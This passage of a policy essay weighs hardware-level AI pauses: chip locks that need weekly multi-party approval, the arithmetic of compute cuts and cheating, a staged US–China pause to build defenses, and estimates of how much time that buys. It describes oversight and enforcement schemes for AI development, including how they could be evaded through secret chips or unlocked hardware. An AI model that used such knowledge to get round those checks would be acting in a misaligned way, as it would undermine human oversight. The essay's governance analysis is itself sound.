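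Three international bodies would sign weekly approvals for industrial AI machines, and at least one of them would have no military ties. Windows Central notes that the inconvenience of weekly approval is partly meant to discourage governments from extending the system to home computers.

Under the proposed cuts, a training run that now takes three months would take two and a half years with a tenth of the computing power, or 25 years with a hundredth. Better algorithms would gradually offset the cuts. If they reduced the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, they would offset a 90 percent cut in about two years and a 99 percent cut in about four.

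Deeper cuts also make cheating more rewarding. Suppose one country secretly keeps 5 percent of the world's chips running at full speed. If everyone else cuts their computing power by 90 percent, the cheater has about half as much as all of them combined. If they cut it by 99 percent, the cheater has more than five times as much. A severe pause therefore requires much better inspection than a mild one.

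Requiring all three signatures lets any one body start a pause or prolong it. If each body had an independent 5 percent chance per year of refusing to sign without good reason, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 14 percent. Requiring only two signatures would cut that chance to below 1 percent, but a single body that noticed a real danger could no longer stop the machines on its own.

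Someone would also have to make every manufacturer install the lock and deal with countries that built chips without it. Coinlive reports that one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, which the critic did not expect to happen. Buterin agreed that the task is daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

He wants equal limits for everyone, organized through cooperation. He rejects Leopold Aschenbrenner's alternative, in which the United States would first gain a decisive advantage and then force China to accept limits. Equal limits would be fairer and less threatening, but someone would still have to deal with a country that refused them. Of all the measures here, the chip pause comes closest to reintroducing a securing actor.

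### A pause that makes time for defense

Seth Herd hopes that an early period with several AGI owners will lead to a permanent enforcer. A mixed plan could work the other way around, with a temporary enforcer giving people time to build defenses that no longer need one. It might have four steps:

1. For six months, AI companies admit inspectors, governments count the chips in large data centers, and defenders get the best existing models.
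2. The United States and China cut the computing power available for frontier AI by 90 percent for two years. Companies work on alignment, while governments stockpile respirators, secure power grids and pay programmers to fix open-source software.
3. The two countries restore computing power in stages, as independent teams repeatedly fail to break the new defenses.
4. The limits end, and defenses, liability and mutual checks keep the risk low.

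Two years is much longer than the delay companies' current steps would provide. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates these delays with a model of AI progress, and its figures are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
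| Waiting period of 14 days, if kept up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. He wants inspectors inside the companies, then coordination among democracies, and eventually as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. But he considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country probably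 won't be enough.

Whether two years is enough also depends on the defense. Suppose AI that could help terrorists start a pandemic is two years away, and stockpiling respirators takes four. A two-year pause would delay the AI until the stockpile was ready. But if fitting most buildings with clean-air equipment takes 15 years, the same pause would only shorten the time between the AI's arrival and that protection from 13 years to 11.

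The mixed plan still has a securing actor while the pause lasts. The United States and China might restrain each other without one, since either could resume work if it caught the other cheating. But they would also have to stop other countries from overtaking them, perhaps by withholding chips or threatening sabotage, and a coalition that can compel everyone else is a securing actor even if its members distrust each other.

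Ending the pause raises the same problem, because whoever decides that the defenses are good enough controls the world's access to frontier AI. If both governments have to agree, either can demand concessions before it lets work resume. An automatic end date would prevent this and end the coalition's power on schedule, but it would also end the pause even if the electrical grids were still insecure.

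The coalition couldn't extend the pause indefinitely. If Buterin is right that laptops can do what supercomputers could do about five years earlier, inspecting large data centers would eventually stop being enough. The coalition would then have to control ordinary computers too, which his proposal tries to avoid. The plan therefore leads to a distributed exit only if defenses are ready before dangerous AI can run on hardware that nobody can monitor.
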